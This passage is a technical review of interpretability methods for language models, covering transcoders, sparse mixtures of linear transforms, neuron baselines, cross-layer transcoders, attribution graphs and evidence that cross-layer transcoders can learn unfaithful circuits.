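Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices, which here would be 6, to the training loss. Full Jacobians take a lot of computation for a real model, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖², which gives the same result on average up to a constant. In the toy model this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three coordinates were still slightly inaccurate.

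He presents this as a preliminary idea with known problems. A transcoder can lower the new penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features hardly activate but affect the derivatives a lot. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the layer's Jacobian will include small terms for those other things, and a good transcoder should ignore them.

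### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Another response is to change the units. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, argued that transcoders break computations into too many small pieces. Their example is the lookup-table features for addition. A transcoder needs one for every combination of digits, while the model may be using a more general geometric method. Their replacement, called a MOLT, is

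f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

Here φ is the activation function. Like a transcoder feature, each unit has an encoder vector eₜ that determines when it is active. When active, the unit applies a matrix UₜVₜ to the input, whereas a transcoder feature adds a fixed vector.

MOLTs can match an MLP layer's Jacobian more easily than transcoders can, because each MOLT unit can contribute a matrix of rank up to 512. Each active transcoder feature contributes a matrix of rank one, so a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most, however complicated the MLP layer is. In an 18-layer research model, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian similarity to the MLP than transcoders at equal L0, and larger transcoders seemed to do worse on this measure than smaller ones. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error at equal L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times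 as much compute. Comparing at equal L0 favors MOLTs, because one active matrix can do far more than one active vector, although Lindsey and colleagues did match the total number of parameters in their main comparison.

However, MOLTs are harder to interpret. It is usually clear what activates a unit (full stops for one, Spanish text for another), but much less clear what its matrix does. A MOLT unit has no decoder vector, so researchers also need SAEs before and after the layer to work out which features each matrix connects. The team ranked these connections by strength but found them difficult to interpret, probably because of the same interference that affects virtual weights. Examining the units on individual prompts worked better, although some units still had no clear role.

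### Neurons as the baseline

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared a transcoder with neurons on a task that others had studied in GPT2-small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 37. The eleventh MLP layer is important for this task. They ran the prompt with all 100 possible two-digit years, ranked the layer's neurons and the transcoder's features by how much their activations varied, and kept only the top k neurons or features. They then measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones.

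On the greater-than task, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. The most important features activate on years in a certain range and promote later years. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it promotes all years about equally. Performance improved when the researchers removed that feature, but it never reached that of the original layer. The result may also understate what neurons can do, because the researchers chose them by variance, which is a crude method. On subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons after they improved the attribution method.

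Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how much transcoders add to the neurons at all. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, whose MLPs are gated. A gated neuron takes two dot products with the input, g and u, and its activation is roughly their product when it is strongly active. Since

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

a large positive activation needs an input along the sum of the neuron's two input vectors, and a large negative one needs an input along their difference. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, each with its own encoder vector. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron.

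Neuron features are a minority of the features but are active more than ten times as often as the others. In the per-layer transcoders two-thirds of the way through the model, they made up from 47% of feature activations in Qwen 3 1.7B to 83% in Gemma 3 27B. They were rare in early layers. A typical neuron feature in Gemma 3 4B was active about a third as often as its neuron, so these features are not exact copies of neurons.

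They were also more reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features with a close match in the other run:

| Features in transcoder | Features with a match | Matched features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
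| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only doubled the number of reproducible features, which suggests that most features in a very wide transcoder depend on chance. The number rose to roughly 20,480, or two for each neuron in the layer, but slightly more than half of the reproducible features in the widest transcoder were not neuron features.

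The features a transcoder learns depend heavily on its starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors to neuron directions, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. So very different sets of features can fit the same layer about equally well, and low reconstruction error can't show which set, if any, matches the model's own computation.

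In their Jacobian test, the neuron features matched the MLP much better than the other features did. The Jacobian of a whole transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to that of the MLP. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Even a good transcoder would score well below 1 because of the rank limit and the blurring from superposition. The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is still hard to explain if the other features are faithful, although the test covers only very small changes to the input.

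The researchers then built a replacement from the neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token. They judged it by reconstruction error and by KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones. It did badly on both. After they trained a linear map to correct its output, its KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but its reconstruction error stayed much higher. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour. The comparison gives the neurons some advantage, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained on squared error.

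Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three transcoders, and removing those features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the less neuron-like features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect.

Transcoders do have an advantage on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for the single transcoder feature and the single neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never did. The neurons still separated the test examples well, with a mean score of 0.988 where 1 is perfect, but they were not specific to the phrase. Mixture-of-experts models have many more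 neurons and run only a fraction of them at each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are only moderately active. Their strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features, but their consistency fell noticeably across the full range of activations. Korznikov and colleagues' model shows how a neuron can come to mix meanings. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer of 8,192, and each neuron in the smaller MLP combined about 150 neurons from the sparse layer.

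A transcoder can sometimes separate the unrelated meanings that a single neuron responds to. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate, and all three also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder's features at that layer each combine two to four neurons, and some are specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, but they are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features.

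## What do cross-layer transcoders add, and what can they hide?

A circuit built from per-layer transcoders often contains long chains of near-duplicate features, because the same concept appears in one layer after another. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the residual stream grows across layers in many models, and the model rescales it before each MLP layer. Information from an early layer therefore becomes fainter unless later layers write it again. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the concept with a single feature instead of a chain of repeats.

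### The architecture

A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer. It has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. If x_k is the vector entering MLP layer k and y_l is the output of MLP layer l, then

z_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k x_k)

ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l z_1 + W_dec,2→l z_2 + … + W_dec,l→l z_l

So the estimate for layer 3 adds up contributions from features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. Training fits all the layers together by minimising

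Σ ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · z_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. The vector d_i is feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c and λ are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts active features.

The links between features are still fixed. The virtual weight from a feature that reads at layer 2 to one that reads at layer 5 is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for layers 2, 3 and 4.

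### From replacement model to attribution graph

Substituting the CLT's estimates for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. Its errors compound, because an error in one layer changes the inputs to features in later layers. The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random but kept only those where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. This removed the easy cases, so the two models probably agree more often on ordinary text.

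A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. It uses the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run on that prompt. As Marks and colleagues did with SAEs, the researchers also add the reconstruction error back in, as a constant vector at each layer and token position. All of the local model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

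The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, active features, errors and likely next tokens. A link's weight is how much the earlier node contributes to the later node's input. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that computes these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

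One of the original examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". The researchers had to group features by hand to see this. For example, three features on "Digital" respond to the word in different contexts, but only its initial D matters on this prompt.

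An unpruned graph can have millions of links. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each link and scale every node's incoming links to sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its links, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. They keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then drop weak links. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links. Because the method uses absolute values, two strong links that cancel both count as important.

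### How much do the graphs explain?

The 10-million-feature CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is less strict, because it averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors (80% and 50% here).

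The figures that Ameisen and colleagues give for CLTs and per-layer transcoders come from single graphs:

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | an analogy between capital cities |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |

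CLTs also scored better on average over a larger set of prompts. Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs raised the average scores more than any other change they tried.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint replication by researchers from five organisations, found a smaller advantage for CLTs. It compared them with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, using roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at a given L0, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. When the researchers fine-tuned transcoders to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, the predictions improved but the replacement score did not. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the replacement model would behave like the original without error corrections.

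CLTs need more computation per feature than per-layer transcoders, because they have about n/2 times as many decoder parameters in a model with n layers. But they need fewer features, and Ameisen and colleagues found that they perform at least as well with the same training compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a 2-million-feature CLT on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and a 5-million-feature CLT on Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open CLT trained on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and reports replacement scores of about 0.8, though on different models and prompts from Anthropic's.

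*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares CLT features on the greater-than task with neurons that earlier researchers had identified in GPT2-small. Some features clearly promoted later years, but many were narrower than the neurons. One affected the output only when the first year ended in a number from 6 to 14. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

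Some graphs explain almost nothing because they contain too many error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that errors block the important paths in many other graphs.

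### Why an exact match is not enough

The local replacement model would match the original on its prompt even if the CLT were useless. If no feature ever activated, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs. The error terms also stay constant when something else changes, so the two models can then differ. Suppose an MLP output is 5 and the CLT's estimate is 3, so the error is 2. If a change to the input raises the true output to 6 but the CLT's estimate only to 3.2, the local model gives 5.2 instead of 6.

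Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much later features changed. The average Spearman correlation (a correlation of rankings) between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. Such tests are partly independent of the replacement model because the original model produces the result, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues.

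But the correlation makes the graphs look somewhat better than they are. It uses absolute values, so an effect in the wrong direction still counts as a success. It is also a real test only of indirect effects, which pass through further features. Direct links are almost certain to pass, because the intervention removes the same decoder vectors that define them while attention stays fixed.

A second test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the shifts. Cosine similarities were roughly the same for per-layer transcoders, so the CLT's shorter graphs were not clearly more faithful on this test.

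The interventions in individual case studies were more successful, though also coarser. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often by more than switching them off, and picked the range of layers with the largest effect. These results support the rough outline of a circuit better than its individual links.

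### Merged features and skipped steps

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT graph merges them into features at layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of features reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show that interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

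Nobody knows the true circuit in that case. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) therefore uses a tiny network whose circuit the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where every input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

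and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The second layer uses the results of the first. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both e and g are 1, so i is 1. If c changes to −1, g falls to 0 and so does i.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without activating a single second-layer feature. It used eight first-layer features. Four of them each recognise one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and write the outputs of both layers directly. A simplified version of one is

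ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This feature is 1 for the inputs above and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Its decoder vectors can write 1 to e and g in the first layer and 1 to i in the second. The resulting graph has links from the inputs to i but none from e and g to i, although cutting those links would break the original network. Per-layer transcoders learned the correct second step. The CLT had no reconstruction error, so its graph would get a perfect replacement score even though it misses half the circuit.

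The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The CLT needs first-layer features anyway to reconstruct the first layer, and giving one of them a second decoder vector increases the penalty less than using a separate feature. Concatenating two decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, while two separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 2. With c = 1 and activations of 1, the tanh penalty is about 0.89 for the single feature and 1.52 for the pair. If the CLT uses TopK instead of a penalty, the extra decoder vector doesn't count toward the sparsity limit.

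Some readers doubted that this matters, because a single layer can compute the whole function and the CLT gives the right output on all 16 inputs. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the model gets its answer. Another reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original network disagree, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. The simplified features do fail on such inputs. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original network gives e = 2 and i = 1, but all four simplified features stay at 0, so they give i = 0. A trained CLT might behave differently on this input.

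### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

The same researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT2-small. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers trained those layers jointly too, so the imbalance probably comes from the cross-layer decoders rather than from joint training.

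On several dozen prompts run through Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a public CLT's contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers, while the contribution from Google's per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth. This comparison is weaker because different teams trained the two sets. A CLT feature's links also combine everything it writes at later layers, so a feature that reads at the first layer counts as early even if it has its main effect at layer 20. A CLT that correctly merged repeated features would also have more of its contribution come from early layers.

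Early concentration isn't inevitable, at least in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Most of each layer's reconstructed output came from that layer's own features for tokens representing parts of an image, but from the features of many layers for the token summarising the whole image.

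The most concrete language-model example is the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In Gemma 2 2B, the per-layer graph combines features that promote forms of "sell" with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 other texts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Steering them negatively changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This suggests that general grammar contributes to the model's predictions even on memorised text.

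In the CLT graph, the researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. The graph's "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which just identify tokens. A researcher who read only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the memorised sentence.

The steering results suggest that the verb features matter, but they don't show how the model normally produces "sell". The researchers acknowledge that the CLT might be right and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. One reader suggested the simpler explanation that this CLT failed to learn one feature. We can't tell from a single case whether CLTs have occasional gaps or a systematic bias.

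### Sparsity across layers and possible fixes

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on where CLTs place their features. It describes two versions of a CLT trained on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, both with 360 active features per token. One version used ten features in every layer. The other kept the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers, so the number in each layer could vary.

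The pooled version activated 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10–22, where reconstruction is hardest, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 active features, far more than expected from its low error. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features, for which having extra decoders has little downside. Their scoring rule may also contribute, because it multiplies a feature's activation by the length of its joined decoder vectors, which favours features that write to many layers.

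So the early layers have more than their share of the features, but unlike in GPT2-small, they don't have most of them. These counts can't show whether middle-layer features also skip steps. Pooling reduced the average reconstruction error only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%, and increased it in the last nine layers. Over 100 prompts, the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902.

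The researchers who built the XOR network suggest several changes to training, none of which they had tested systematically:

- The penalty could add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that two vectors of length 1 cost 2 instead of 1.41. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, and found the constant c harder to set.
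- Each feature could write to only the next few layers. With a limit of five, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. Features could still skip steps within those five layers, and long chains of duplicates would partly return.
- Training could penalise large differences in L0 between layers, although this might create spurious features in layers that do little.
- Training could reward features whose activations track those of the neurons in each layer.

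They also propose a test for whether a CLT feature has merged repeats or skipped a step. A researcher would block a later layer of the original model from reading what an earlier layer wrote for that feature. The behaviour should survive if the layers were only repeating the same information, but break if the later layer was using an intermediate result, as in the XOR network.
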